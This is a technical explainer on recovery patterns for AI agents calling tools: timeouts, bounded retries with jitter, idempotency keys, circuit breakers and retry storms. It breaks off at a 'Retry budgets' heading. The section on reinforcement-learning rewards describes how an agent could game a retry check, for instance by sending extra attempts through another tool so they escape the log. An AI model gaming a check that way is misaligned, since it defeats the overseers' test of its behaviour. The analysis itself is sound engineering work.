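# Timeouts, backoff, idempotency keys and circuit breakers as recovery behaviors for AI agents

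## The recovery patterns and the tests built to check them

A distributed system consists of programs on separate machines that cooperate by sending messages over a network. Large online shops, banks and video services work this way. In a shop, for example, one program keeps the catalogue, another takes payments and another sends email, and each depends on several others. Any of these programs, or the network between them, can fail while the rest keep running. Engineers have settled on a small set of habits for handling such failures, such as limiting how long a program waits for a reply and how many times it repeats a failed request.

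AI agents met the same problem when they began to use the same services. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model can write a tool call, which is a structured request to an outside program, for example to run a search, make a payment or write to a database. The software around the model, called the harness, executes the call, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again, until the model produces a final answer or the harness ends the loop. Each tool has a tool contract, the guarantees it gives callers about whether they can safely repeat a call, whether they can read results back, and how soon. For a payment tool, the contract covers whether a second identical request charges the customer again, whether the caller can look up past charges, and how long a new charge takes to appear in that lookup.

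### One charge and the places where it can fail

Suppose an agent has to charge a customer 40 dollars. The model writes a tool call with the customer's number and the amount, and the harness sends it to a payment service as a network request and waits for a reply. AWS's *Challenges with distributed systems* divides this kind of exchange into eight steps, each of which can fail on its own. For the charge, the steps are as follows.

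| Step | What can go wrong | Has the customer paid? |
|---|---|---|
| Send the request | The network refuses the connection or loses the message | No |
| Deliver the request | The payment server crashes just after receiving it | No |
| Check the request | The service rejects it as invalid | No |
| Record the charge | The service tries to write the charge and fails | No, unless part of the write survived |
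| Send the reply | The service records the charge, then cannot answer | Yes |
| Deliver the reply | The network loses the answer | Yes |
| Check the reply | The harness cannot parse the answer | Yes, if the answer reported success |
| Record the result | The harness receives the answer and crashes before saving it | Yes, if the answer reported success |

When the network refuses a connection, the harness can be sure that the service received nothing. After other failures it usually can't be sure, because a lost request, a server crash on receipt and a lost reply all look the same to the caller, which receives no reply before the timeout. AWS labels this result UNKNOWN and uses a bank withdrawal to show how poorly it fits ordinary code, which has branches only for success and failure. An ambiguous timeout is one after which the caller cannot tell whether the action took effect.

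An agent adds two places where a call can go wrong, since the model can write the wrong amount into the call or misread the result. In a conventional service, an engineer writes the code that handles each outcome in advance. An agent's harness may also handle the error itself, or it may add the error message to the model's input, in which case the recovery depends on what the model produces next.

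The right recovery depends largely on how long the fault lasts. A transient fault clears by itself, as when a network drops one packet. An intermittent fault comes and goes, as when one of several identical servers is broken and only the requests that reach it fail. A permanent fault, such as an expired password, lasts until someone fixes the cause. A caller can rarely tell from one error message which kind of fault it faces, although some services provide a hint. AWS, for example, separates retryable errors, which indicate a temporary problem, from fatal errors, which mean the service has rejected the request for good.

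### The six patterns

Six patterns cover most of this ground.

- A timeout is a limit on how long a caller waits for a reply. It answers the call that hangs, which would otherwise tie up the caller's resources for as long as the other side stays silent.
- With bounded retries and backoff, a caller repeats a failed request a limited number of times and waits longer before each attempt. This answers transient faults, and the limit and the waits keep the repeats from burying a service that is already overloaded.
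- An idempotency key is an identifier that the caller sends with a request so that the service carries out repeats of it at most once. It answers the lost reply, where the charge went through and the caller sends it again.
- A circuit breaker is a component that stops calls to a failing dependency for a while, then tests whether it has recovered. It answers the long outage, during which every further call costs time and adds load for no benefit.
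- A bulkhead is a separate resource limit for each dependency, named after the partitions that keep a leak in one part of a ship. It answers the slow dependency that would otherwise occupy every worker the caller has.
- Graceful degradation means delivering a reduced but correct result when a dependency is unavailable. It answers the loss of something the user can do without: in *Automating chaos experiments in production* (2019), which describes testing at Netflix, the example is the service that processes ratings, whose failure viewers should not even notice.

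The usual source for such lists is *Release It!* (2007) by the software engineer Michael Nygard, which has a chapter called "Stability Patterns". The second edition (2018) extends its coverage to microservices, which are applications built from many small, single-purpose services. Nygard's patterns only partly match the six. His slides *Failure Comes in Flavors*, which present the patterns, include timeouts, circuit breakers and bulkheads by name, but mention graceful degradation only as a responsibility of the code that calls a circuit breaker. They treat retries mainly as a bad habit, because Nygard holds that faults cluster. In his view, a problem with a remote system tends to last minutes or even hours, so an immediate second attempt will most likely fail too. He bases this on experience and gives no measurements. The slides don't mention idempotency keys. *Resilient Microservices* (Mohammad,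 2025), a later review of 26 studies, covers all six together and lists unsafe retries and duplicates among the typical causes of one type of failure, in which the records of different services come to disagree.

### What a resilience test asserts

Including a recovery pattern in the code does not guarantee that it works. *Gremlin* (Heorhiadi, Rajagopalan and colleagues, 2016) reviewed published post-mortems of five outages at well-known internet companies, one of which lasted 48 hours, and found missing or faulty failure-handling logic. At Twilio in 2013, a database failure caused the billing service to charge customers repeatedly. The paper's explanation is that developers may well have written recovery code but do not find out whether it works until something breaks. Fault injection lets them find out earlier by deliberately causing failures and observing how the system responds.

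*On Representing Resilience Requirements of Microservice Architecture Systems* (Yin and Du, 2019) defines resilience as the ability to keep service performance acceptable during a disruption and then return it to normal. This definition suggests that testers should measure results after introducing a fault. Krasnovsky and Zorkin (2025), in *Model Discovery and Graph Simulation*, did so by killing 30% of the containers (the packaged, running copies of services) in a benchmark social network and computing the share of requests that succeeded. That share was 0.186 with one copy of each service and 0.305 when five of the services had three copies each.

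A score like this measures how much of the system kept working, but not how the callers behaved. A service that retried every failed call twenty times could raise the score while overloading the services it calls. A double charge would count as a success if it ended in a success message.

Gremlin tests the behavior. Services interact only over the network, so a proxy (a program that sits between two services and relays their messages) can both fake a failure and record the reaction, with no change to the application's code. The paper's introductory example has a service A that calls a service B, and an engineer who expects A to retry failed calls no more than five times. The test runs like this:

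1. The engineer writes a recipe of two lines. One declares B overloaded, and the other asserts that A has bounded retries towards B, with a limit of five. She also supplies a graph of which service calls which.
2. Gremlin translates "overloaded" into rules for the proxies. In the published recipe, a quarter of the requests get an immediate "service unavailable" error and the rest get a delay of 100 milliseconds. B itself stays healthy throughout.
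3. Gremlin installs the rules on the proxy beside every running copy of A.
4. The engineer sends test requests through the application, with identifiers that let the proxies tell them from real traffic.
5. The proxies apply the rules and log each message with its time, its status and any fault they added.
6. A checker reads the log. Once it has found five error replies, it counts A's further requests to B over the next minute, and the test fails if there are more than five.

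The engineer wanted at most five retries, but the last step of the code as printed lets five errors go by and then allows five more requests, so a service that made ten attempts would pass. This hardly matters when a person is trying to write a sensible retry loop, but it matters more if something is searching for ways to pass the test.

The checks for the other patterns are similar. For a circuit breaker, the log should show no requests for a set period after a set number of failures. For a timeout, the calling service should respond to its own callers within a maximum time. For a bulkhead, requests to healthy services should continue while one dependency is slow. The engineer can also run the checks in sequence, crashing B to test for a circuit breaker only after A has passed the retry test.

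Heorhiadi and colleagues tried this on ElasticPress, a plugin that improves search in the blogging software WordPress by using a separate search server. When that server was unreachable or returned an error, the plugin degraded gracefully by falling back to WordPress's ordinary search. But whenever they delayed the search server's traffic, WordPress slowed down by at least the same amount, so the plugin had no timeout. They then made 100 requests in a row fail and delayed the next 100 by three seconds. All the delayed requests took at least three seconds, which showed that the plugin also lacked a working circuit breaker, since one would have answered some of them immediately. A test that checked only whether users got search results would have missed both defects. In a separate trial at IBM, one team found bugs in its failure handling while writing a test recipe, before running anything.

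The pattern checks listed in the paper leave a gap for payments. They cover timeouts, retries, circuit breakers and bulkheads but not idempotency keys, and the logs record messages rather than charges. The published abort recipes also stop the request before it reaches the service, so the service never acts on it. To reproduce the lost reply, a tester has to let the charge go through, discard the reply, and then count the charges in the payment service's own records.

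### Finding the faults worth injecting

With Gremlin, the engineer chooses which faults to inject. *Service-Level Fault Injection Testing* (Meiklejohn, Estrada and colleagues, 2021) presents Filibuster, a prototype meant to automate that choice. According to a blog post on the method by Meiklejohn (2021), Filibuster starts with a test that passes when nothing goes wrong. Each time the application calls another service during that test, Filibuster schedules an extra run for every way the call can fail, then explores the combinations. Three calls that can each succeed, time out or fail to connect give up to 27 runs. The developer then adds conditional assertions. In an example modelled on the audiobook service Audible, one assertion requires that the book still play if the statistics service has failed.

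Filibuster extends Gremlin's approach by covering the faults systematically and letting developers assert what the user should receive. For example, a developer could require that after any fault in the agent's payment step, the order stays open and the customer's account shows at most one charge. Someone still has to decide the right result in each case. Filibuster also leaves out malformed and incorrect replies, which Nygard had proposed to cover with a fake remote server that sends random data or answers at one byte per second.

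More recent work concentrates on combinations and on where to make repairs. An application with a cache and a database may survive the loss of either and fail when it loses both. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FastFI*, write the condition for failure as a logical formula: a request fails when every alternative path through the system contains at least one failed call,

(a₁ or a₂ or …) and (b₁ or b₂ or …) and …

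where each bracket is one path and each letter stands for "this call fails". The smallest sets of failures that make the formula true are the combinations worth injecting. With four paths of 30 calls each, a general-purpose solver needed more than 164,661 seconds, nearly two days, to find them. FastFI uses a search suited to formulas of this shape and cut total fault-injection time by 76.12% on average over four benchmark applications.

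It then ranks the call sites, the places in a program's code where it calls another service, by how much protecting them would help. Tan and colleagues argue that repairing the called service is often not enough, because no single service controls the network, so many protections have to be in the caller. Their trial on a demonstration shop shows how little protection callers can have. Of 19 combinations of page and failed call, 17 ended in a server error, and only the loss of the advertising service did no harm. In an agent, the caller is the model and the harness together, so protection can go into either.

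### From testing code to training a model

All of these tests check code that an engineer wrote. When one fails, the engineer works out what went wrong and changes the program, generally with some idea of what the test was for. In reinforcement learning, which developers use to train many agents, no engineer interprets each result before the model changes. The model attempts a task many times, and a scoring program assigns each attempt a reward. An algorithm then adjusts the model's policy, meaning how likely it is to take each action in a given situation, so that high-scoring behavior becomes more frequent.

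An outcome reward scores the final result, such as whether the account shows exactly one charge of $40. A process reward scores particular steps along the way, such as whether the agent looked up past charges before it tried again. Choosing between them is like choosing between counting successful requests and checking the caller's behavior, except that a reward also shapes the behavior it measures.

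If Gremlin's retry assertion were used as a process reward, an agent could satisfy it by never retrying anything, by abandoning the payment at the first error, or by making its eleventh attempt through a different tool, where it would not appear in the log of requests to the payment service. An outcome reward would penalize the abandoned payment, but it can still teach an agent to retry unsafely. If every simulated failure happens before the charge takes effect, an agent that blindly resends the request until one succeeds earns the full reward, but it will charge someone twice the first time a reply goes missing. An engineer could make any of these mistakes in code, but a colleague might catch them in review. A trained policy has no retry loop to read, so the developer has to judge it by how it behaves under faults that the training may never have included. For each of the six patterns, the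 developer therefore has to decide whether there is a reward that an agent can earn only by recovering properly, or whether the pattern is safer in the harness, where an engineer writes it once and a test like Gremlin's can check it.

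## Setting a timeout and deciding whether to retry

Before a harness sends the $40 charge, someone must decide how long it should wait for a reply and what should happen if none arrives. The wait depends on how long healthy calls take, and the next step depends on what the failure indicates about its cause.

### Choosing the timeout

*Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, in the Amazon Builders' Library, describes how Amazon's engineers set timeouts. They start with an acceptable rate of false timeouts, which are calls that the caller abandons shortly before a reply would have arrived. For a rate of 0.1%, they set the timeout at the 99.9th percentile of the service's latency, the time within which 999 of every 1,000 past calls finished.

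Mohammad recommends a timeout slightly above the 95th percentile, which would cut off nearly one healthy call in twenty. If a task makes 30 tool calls and each has an independent 5% chance of a false timeout, 79% of tasks will have at least one. With a timeout at the 99.9th percentile, the chance per call falls to 0.1% and the share of tasks affected falls to 3%. However, estimating the 99.9th percentile takes thousands of recorded calls, which a developer who has just connected a new tool won't have.

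A timeout that is too long ties up whatever is waiting. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* describes a system with 1,000 worker threads that receives 1,000 requests per second. Each request normally takes 0.1 seconds, so about 100 threads are busy. If 5% of requests hang and the timeout is 100 seconds, the hanging requests alone would need 5,000 threads (50 requests per second × 100 seconds), five times as many as exist. The system could then serve only 19.6% of its requests, although 95% would otherwise succeed. With a one-second timeout, the hanging requests would occupy about 50 extra threads, and only those requests would fail.

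A timeout that is too short causes needless retries, and the added load slows the service further. The risk is greatest when response times barely vary. If half of all calls finish in 10 milliseconds and nearly all in 12, a slowdown of 3 milliseconds makes almost every call time out at once, so Amazon's engineers add some padding to the timeout. They also allow for network delay when the caller is across the internet. In one Amazon system with a timeout of about 20 milliseconds, a few calls failed after every deployment because the timer also covered setting up a secure connection, which took longer than the timeout. The team eventually fixed this by opening the connections before a new server received traffic.

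Response times can vary far more for the tools that agents use. *SPORK* (2026) measured tool calls on BrowseComp, a benchmark of web research tasks, and found a median of 1.19 seconds but a 95th percentile of 70 seconds. A six-second timeout, about five times the median, would abandon more than one call in twenty. A 70-second timeout would make the agent wait over a minute each time a tool had stopped responding. BrowseComp agents both search and load pages, so separate timeouts for the two would probably help.

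Writes should have a longer timeout than reads, because after a false timeout on a payment, the agent doesn't know whether the payment went through. A false timeout on a search leads only to one repeated search.

### Passing on the time that remains

Calls with sensible individual timeouts can still take too long in total. Google describes a server A that gives server B ten seconds to answer. B spends eight seconds before calling server C, then gives C a fixed timeout of 20 seconds. C starts work on the request five seconds later, three seconds after A stopped waiting.

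Deadline propagation prevents this by giving each nested call only the time that remains. If A starts with 30 seconds and uses seven, B gets 23, and if B uses four, C gets 19. The *Deadlines* documentation for gRPC, a framework for calls between services, defines a deadline as a point in time and a timeout as a duration. Because the clocks on two machines may differ, gRPC passes on the remaining duration instead of the deadline. It sets no deadline by default, so a client can wait forever if the developer forgets to set one.

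The same arithmetic applies to an agent that hands part of its task to a sub-agent, which is a second agent with its own loop. Suppose a user's request has to finish within 120 seconds:

1. The main agent spends 15 seconds planning, which leaves 105. The harness reserves 20 seconds for writing the final answer and gives the sub-agent 85.
2. The sub-agent spends 10 seconds deciding which page to load, which leaves 75. The harness reserves 10 of those for its summary.
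3. The page-loading tool has a usual timeout of 70 seconds, but only 65 are available, so the harness sets the timeout to 65.

The last step sets the timeout to the smaller of the tool's usual timeout and the time left after the reserve. Two sub-agents that run in parallel each get the full 85 seconds because they share a deadline. Retries use the same allowance, so a page load that takes all 65 seconds leaves no time for a second attempt.

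The calculation of remaining time has to include the time the model spends generating text. *Timely Machine* (2026) defines an agent's total time as the sum of generation time and tool time over all its steps. In the *SPORK* measurements, tools accounted for 16%, 19% and 37% of total time on three benchmarks, so a harness that subtracted only tool time would badly overestimate the time left.

Leaving this bookkeeping to the model would be risky. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), pairs of language-model agents negotiated a hiring package within 240, 300 or 360 seconds. Agents told only the total time at the start did not reliably adapt as it ran out. Reporting the time at each step may not be enough. *AgentTime* (2026) describes an earlier test, TicToc, in which agents with timestamps still misjudged when their information was too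 old. A harness can report the remaining time so that the model can choose a shorter plan, but ordinary code should enforce the limit.

When a timeout expires, the caller stops waiting, but the tool may keep working. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, recommends a timeout on every request. Progress messages may reset the timeout, but a fixed maximum should still apply. When a request times out, the client should cancel it, but the cancellation can arrive after the tool has finished, and some tools do not support cancellation. MCP also advises the client to ignore any reply that arrives after it has cancelled. For a payment, that reply might be the only message showing whether the charge went through, so it is worth logging in the harness.

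Google advises servers to check the remaining time before each stage of a request. For an agent, this check matters most before a write. If a charge can take ten seconds and only four remain, it is better not to start it, because it could take effect after the agent has stopped waiting (a late commit).

### Sorting the error

An agent can respond to a failed call in four ways. HTTP, the protocol behind most web services, has numeric status codes that help the agent choose between them.

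| Response | Typical signs | What the agent or harness does |
|---|---|---|
| Retry after waiting | 429 (too many requests), 503 (service unavailable), a refused connection | Sends the same request again after a pause, a limited number of times |
| Repair the arguments | 400 (bad request), a missing field, a tool whose schema has changed | Rereads the tool's definition, corrects the call and sends the new version |
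| Stop and report | Permission denied, an expired password, an outage that outlasts the retries | Makes no more calls to the tool and tells the user what remains undone |
| Treat the outcome as unknown | A write that timed out or lost its connection after sending | Finds out whether the action took effect before repeating it |

The order of the checks matters:

1. Could the failed call have changed anything? If it was a write, and nothing proves that it did not run, the outcome is unknown, whatever the error message says about trying again.
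2. Does the error identify something wrong with the request? If so, repair it. A second attempt makes sense only if the new arguments address the complaint.
3. Does the error show that the caller lacks permission, or that someone else has to act? If so, stop.
4. Otherwise, wait and retry until the stopping rule below ends the attempts.

An agent can't always decide whether to retry from the status code alone. HTTP puts client errors, which repeating the same request should not fix, in the 400s and server errors, which may clear, in the 500s. But 429 (too many requests) is in the 400s and does clear. Amazon's engineers note that a 404 (not found) can also turn into a success a moment later, when a system takes time to copy new data to all its machines. The right response to a code can also depend on the tool. Sample code from AWS retries after both 429 and 504 (gateway timeout), which is fine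 for a search. But a 504 on a payment means that an intermediary received no timely answer from the service behind it, which may have already charged the customer. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) accepts a retry after a timeout only if an idempotency key guarantees that it is safe or there is proof that the action never ran.

Besides the conventional responses to a failed request, an agent can repair the request. Google advises against ever retrying a malformed request, because ordinary client code would send the same mistake again. A language model, however, can read the error message and write a different request. For this reason, Model Context Protocol's *Input validation errors as tool execution errors* moved input validation errors into the category that clients should show to the model.

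That category is very broad. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) uses the same error flag for failures of an outside service, invalid arguments and violations of business rules. The guidance for tool authors in Model Context Protocol's *Handling errors* likewise treats a misspelled book title and an upstream service that timed out as the same kind of error. The misspelled title needs correcting, while the timeout may require waiting or, after a write, checking whether the write went through. As *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) explains, a tool failure reaches the model only as text in its conversation history, so the model may have only the message's wording to guide its response. A tool author can help by stating in that message whether the request ran and whether repeating it is safe.

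Models both persist too long and give up too early. *When Tools Fail* (2026) includes cases in which a model hit a permanent error and still called the tools that depended on the missing result. In one, the model had recognized that the data was corrupt and continued anyway. *ComplexMCP* (2026) describes the opposite tendency, to abandon a task over a temporary error that a retry might have cleared. A blanket instruction to be more persistent, or less, would therefore fix one mistake and worsen the other.

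### How often the faults last: MCP-Injector

Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on how many faults clear by themselves. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate this from public bug reports and proposed code changes in 1,774 repositories of MCP tools. After filtering, they had GPT-4o classify 57,240 discussion threads by type of failure and persistence. Two researchers labelled a sample of 117 threads by hand, with high agreement. Most threads described no failure. Among the 13,824 that gave a usable label, 91.3% of the faults were permanent, 8.0% intermittent and 0.75% transient. Explicit error messages made up 71.2%, output that was wrong without any warning 19.1%, and delays and hangs the remaining 9.7%.

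The team then built MCP-Injector, a proxy that injects faults into an agent's tool calls in these proportions. They ran 25 tasks three times each with two openly available models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B. Each model ran in three agent stacks (ready-made harnesses), which were the one supplied with the benchmark MCP-Bench, OpenAI's Agents SDK and LangChain. Every combination ran without the proxy, with an idle proxy and with faults, for a total of 1,350 runs, 450 of them with faults. Another language model graded the results.

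Faults cut the average task-completion score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. Between 88% and 97% of runs still finished, depending on the stack and the model, but usually with a much worse answer.

This drop is weaker evidence about recovery skills than it seems. Once the injector drew a permanent fault, it applied that fault to every later call to any tool, so neither retrying nor switching tools could help. The sensible response was often to stop and report the failure, but the grading did not reward that. One agent scored zero after telling the user that the map search was unavailable and offering to try another approach.

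The larger model tolerated faults about as well as the smaller one, keeping about the same share of its fault-free score (p = 0.96), although the confidence interval is wide enough to include a modest difference in either direction. Under faults, the larger model finished 91.1% of its runs and the smaller one finished 95.6%. About half of that gap also appeared without faults, and the rest could be chance. Both models come from one family, and frontier models may behave differently.

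The evidence that the stack matters is only suggestive. MCP-Bench agents lost 0.93 more points to faults than LangChain agents did (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 1.86), and OpenAI agents lost 0.84 more than LangChain agents (−0.08 to 1.77). These intervals are not corrected for multiple comparisons. MCP-Bench agents also made more calls and so encountered more faults (8.6 per run, against 2.3 for LangChain), which makes it hard to tell how much of their larger loss, if any, came from worse error handling.

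Iannillo and colleagues conclude that agents treat every failure as potentially transient, because they found no reasoning in which an agent distinguished a permanent fault from a temporary one. But the agents called the same tool again after only 21% of failed calls. They switched to another tool after 57% and stopped calling tools after 22%. Even so, one agent that repeatedly got access-denied errors noted in its reasoning that this might be a permission problem and that it could stop, then kept trying until it ran out of turns.

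The profile has a major limitation, which Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge: people report faults that persist and that others can reproduce, but rarely a connection that dropped once and worked a second later. The 91.3% is therefore a share of reported faults, and the share is probably lower among the failures an agent meets in daily use. The experiment can't fill this gap, because only 9 of its 1,905 injected faults were transient or intermittent.

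### When to stop retrying

A failed retry is itself evidence about the fault. Suppose that half of all faults are transient, that each retry of a transient fault succeeds with probability 0.5, and that retries of a permanent fault never succeed. Of 100 faults, 50 are transient. After one retry, 25 of those have cleared, and 25 transient and 50 permanent faults remain, so the chance that a remaining fault is transient is 25/75, or 33%. It falls to 20% after a second failed retry and 11% after a third. In general, if p is the initial share of transient faults and q the chance that a retry of one succeeds, then after n failed retries the chance that the fault is transient is

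P(n) = p(1 − q)ⁿ / [p(1 − q)ⁿ + (1 − p)]

and the chance that the next retry succeeds is q × P(n). MCP-Injector's profile provides a second starting point: adding its intermittent and transient faults, both of which a retry might get past, gives p = 8.75%.

| Failed retries so far | Transient, if p = 50% | Next retry succeeds | Transient, if p = 8.75% | Next retry succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
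| 0 | 50% | 25% | 8.75% | 4.4% |
| 1 | 33% | 17% | 4.6% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 20% | 10% | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 11% | 5.6% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 5.9% | 2.9% | 0.6% | 0.3% |

Let V be the value of getting the call to succeed and c the cost of one more attempt, including the waiting time, the model's tokens and the load on the service. Another retry is worthwhile as long as

q × P(n) × V > c

and the agent should stop as soon as this fails. There is no need to look further ahead, because the chance of success falls with every failure: if the next retry isn't worth its cost, no later one will be.

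If success is worth 20 times the cost of a call, the next retry needs a better than 5% chance of working. That allows four retries when p = 50% and none when p = 8.75%. If success is worth 100 times the cost of a call, the limits are six and three. The right number of retries depends heavily on p, the starting share, which nobody has measured well for agents' tools. A developer can estimate it from the harness's logs, separately for each tool and type of error. It should be close to 100% for a 429 and close to zero for a permission error, so the rule is most useful for hangs and vague messages such as "something went wrong".

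The harness can apply the rule by counting attempts, which would have ended the access-denied loop after a few calls. But the rule assumes that each retry has an independent chance of success, whereas retries within the same second mostly hit the same outage. If Nygard is right that remote faults tend to last minutes, q is close to zero for an immediate retry and rises with the wait, so the spacing of attempts matters as much as their number.

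The term c also has to include any harm from doing the action twice. Repeating a search does no harm, but if the first attempt at a charge may have gone through, the harm from repeating it can exceed everything else in the calculation. The rule will then forbid even a first retry unless the payment service can recognize the repeat.

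## Spacing and limiting retries so that they do not cause an outage

A caller that applies the stopping rule can't detect how many others are retrying at the same moment. The Amazon Builders' Library calls retries "selfish" because a client that retries takes more of the server's time to improve its own chance of success. If the service is failing because of overload, thousands of individually sensible retries can prevent it from recovering.

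### Backoff and jitter

With capped exponential backoff, the wait doubles after each failure until it reaches a maximum. If the first retry is number 0, the wait before retry n is

w(n) = min(cap, base × 2ⁿ)

With a base of 1 second and a cap of 30, the first six waits are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 30 seconds. They total 61 seconds, about half of the 120 allowed in the earlier deadline example. Some services include a waiting time in their "too many requests" reply. *A guide for platform teams to tune exponential backoff*, from the web hosting company Vercel, advises callers to use that time instead of the formula.

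The formula does not spread out retries from clients that fail together. *Exponential Backoff and Jitter in Java*, by the database client maker Redisson, describes 500 copies of an application that all time out at once. They run the same code with the same settings, so all 500 retry together 1, 3 and 7 seconds after the timeout. The longer gaps do not reduce the number of requests that arrive at once.

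Jitter breaks up the waves by making part of each wait random. There are three common versions:

- Full jitter draws the whole wait at random: random(0, w(n)).
- Equal jitter keeps half the wait and randomizes the rest: w(n)/2 + random(0, w(n)/2).
- Decorrelated jitter bases each wait on the previous one: min(cap, random(base, 3 × previous wait)).

The table gives the possible waits in seconds, with the same base and cap. For decorrelated jitter, the first retry uses the base as its "previous wait", and the range shown for each later retry is the widest possible.

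| Retry | No jitter | Full jitter | Equal jitter | Decorrelated jitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0–1 | 0.5–1 | 1–3 |
| Second | 2 | 0–2 | 1–2 | 1–9 |
| Third | 4 | 0–4 | 2–4 | 1–27 |
| Fourth | 8 | 0–8 | 4–8 | 1–30 |
| Sixth | 30 | 0–30 | 15–30 | 1–30 |

The best-known comparison of these versions is a simulation by the AWS engineer Marc Brooker, in *Exponential Backoff And Jitter* (2015). In the simplest case, which Bellani quotes in *A simple way to deal with the principal threat to scalability*, many clients try to update the same database row at the same time. One client succeeds in each round and the others retry. If they all retried immediately, 100 clients would need 100 + 99 + … + 1 = 5,050 attempts to make 100 updates.

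Brooker found that backoff without jitter took more attempts and longer to finish than any jittered version. Equal jitter took slightly more attempts than full jitter and much longer to finish. According to Vercel's summary, full jitter makes the fewest attempts and decorrelated jitter finishes slightly sooner. These results are good evidence for adding jitter, but they concern clients that compete for one database row and all eventually succeed, so they don't show how many retries a client should make when the service is down.

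Decorrelated jitter still randomizes some waits after they reach the cap, so Vercel also overstates the problem when it warns that the randomizing stops there. After a 30-second wait, the next one is drawn from 1 to 90 seconds and cut to 30 if it is longer, which happens about two times in three. The clients' earlier random waits also keep their retries apart. The minimum wait is a better reason to choose one version of jitter over another. Full jitter can produce a retry almost immediately. Redisson's client uses equal jitter by default, which guarantees a pause for a database server that may be in the middle of a failover.

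Developers often get backoff from a library and never look at its settings. Lettuce, another Java database client, doubles the wait between reconnection attempts but adds no randomness, so every copy of an application follows the same schedule. Most of AWS's client libraries now support both backoff and jitter.

Clients can also start sending requests at the same time without a shared failure. *Jitter* (Brooker, 2015) cites a simulation by Sally Floyd and Van Jacobson in which network routers that sent periodic messages gradually synchronized. Amazon therefore considers adding jitter to all timers and scheduled jobs. For scheduled jobs, its engineers give each machine its own fixed delay, because a repeating pattern is easier to diagnose than a random one. A developer who schedules hundreds of agents to run on the hour could do the same.

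### Why backoff only postpones some of the load

Backoff changes when retries arrive. *What is Backoff For?* (Brooker, 2022) explains that it may also reduce their number, depending on where the requests come from.

If a worker handles one job at a time and each call takes 0.1 seconds, it sends 74 requests in 7.4 seconds when it retries without waiting. When it waits 1, 2 and 4 seconds between attempts, it sends four in the same time. It can't start its next job while it waits, so backoff reduces first attempts at new jobs as well as retries.

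Now suppose that a website receives 700 new requests every second from independent visitors, that each request fails immediately, and that the site retries each one twice. Without backoff, the load is 2,100 requests per second from the start. With waits of 1 and 2 seconds, it is 700 in the first second, 1,400 in the second and third, and 2,100 from the fourth onwards. Backoff delays the full load by three seconds but doesn't reduce it, because new visitors keep arriving at the same rate while earlier ones wait.

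Brooker's simulations of a long overload are consistent with this arithmetic. Backoff had almost no effect on the extra traffic from retries with very many clients, but was very effective with a limited number of serial clients. In both cases, it helps with short spikes, which last roughly as long as clients are willing to wait, because the postponed requests arrive when the service has capacity for them. He adds that postponed retries can even delay recovery, since the service has to work through them first.

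How well backoff limits load depends on how many agents run in parallel. One agent that waits for each tool result is a serial client, so backing off slows its requests. A company that starts a new agent for every customer message has the same problem as a website, because new agents keep sending requests even if each one backs off perfectly.

### How retries multiply

Let p be the probability that an attempt fails and r the maximum number of retries. The first attempt always happens. The second happens only if the first fails, with probability p, and the third only if both fail, with probability p². The mean number of attempts per request is therefore

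1 + p + p² + … + pʳ = (1 − pʳ⁺¹) / (1 − p)

and it reaches r + 1 when every attempt fails. With two retries and a 10% failure rate, the mean is 1.11, so the retries are cheap as long as failures are rare.

Retries at several layers multiply. Suppose an agent's harness calls a tool, the tool calls a service, and the service calls a database, and that each of the three callers makes up to three attempts. When the database is down, one request from the harness can produce 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 database calls. With partial failures, each layer retries only if all three attempts below it have failed, so the failure rates seen by the three callers are p, p³ and p⁹. Multiplying their mean attempts gives

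(1 − p²⁷) / (1 − p)

which is what a single caller with 26 retries would produce.

| Share of database calls that fail | Mean calls, one layer of retries | Mean calls, three layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 10% | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 50% | 1.75 | 2.00 |
| 90% | 2.71 | 9.42 |
| 100% | 3 | 27 |

The extra layers add little traffic until about half of all calls fail, so a team can run this design for years without noticing the danger. The formula also treats the failure rate p as fixed, but when the database is failing because of overload, each retry raises p, which causes more retries.

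When every layer in a chain retries, the attempts multiply. In Google's example, four attempts at each of three layers make 64, and in Amazon's, three attempts at each of five layers make 243. For operations that use few resources, Amazon usually retries at only one point in the chain. Retrying at the top has the drawback of repeating work that the lower layers have already finished. Google's rule, as both Redisson and Vercel report it, is to retry only in the layer directly above the one that rejected the request. Once that layer stops retrying, it returns an error indicating that the layers above should not retry.

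To apply this rule, a developer first has to find the existing retries. Redisson's client retries a database command four times by default, and Vercel's AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications, retries a failed model call twice. A retry loop added to the harness may be the third in the chain.

### A storm, worked through

Suppose a service can process 1,000 requests per second and receives 700. Its callers time out after one second, make up to three attempts and don't wait between them. The service processes its queue in order and doesn't check whether a request has already timed out. Suppose the service then freezes for five seconds.

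1. In the first second, 700 requests arrive. In the next, 700 new requests and 700 first retries arrive. From the third second on, second retries bring the load to 2,100 per second.
2. When the service resumes, its queue holds 700 + 1,400 + 3 × 2,100 = 8,400 requests.
3. The service processes 1,000 requests per second again, but it starts with ones that are five seconds old, whose callers have left. A request that arrives now has to wait 8.4 seconds.
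4. Every reply comes too late, so callers still make all three attempts for every new request. The load stays at 2,100 and the queue grows by 1,100 per second.

After the fault ends, the service runs at full speed but completes only requests that callers have stopped waiting for. In this worst case, it recovers only if the callers' total attempts fall below its capacity. With three attempts per request, new requests must fall below 333 per second, less than half the traffic the service handled comfortably before the fault. In general, a service with capacity C whose callers make up to r retries is at risk of this kind of storm whenever its normal traffic exceeds C / (r + 1). The same rule applies to an example in Vercel's guide, where a database that can handle 300 queries per second receives 280. A ten-second interruption doubles the load, and the database recovers only if traffic drops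 below 150 queries per second.

A retry storm can also start without a fault. In Google's example, a server with a limit of 10,000 requests per second receives 10,100 and rejects 100. Clients retry those 100 a second later, on top of the next 10,100 requests, and the excess grows by about 100 every second. Even if new traffic then falls to 9,000, the overload may continue if the server spends a lot of its capacity on requests that fail.

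### Retry budgets

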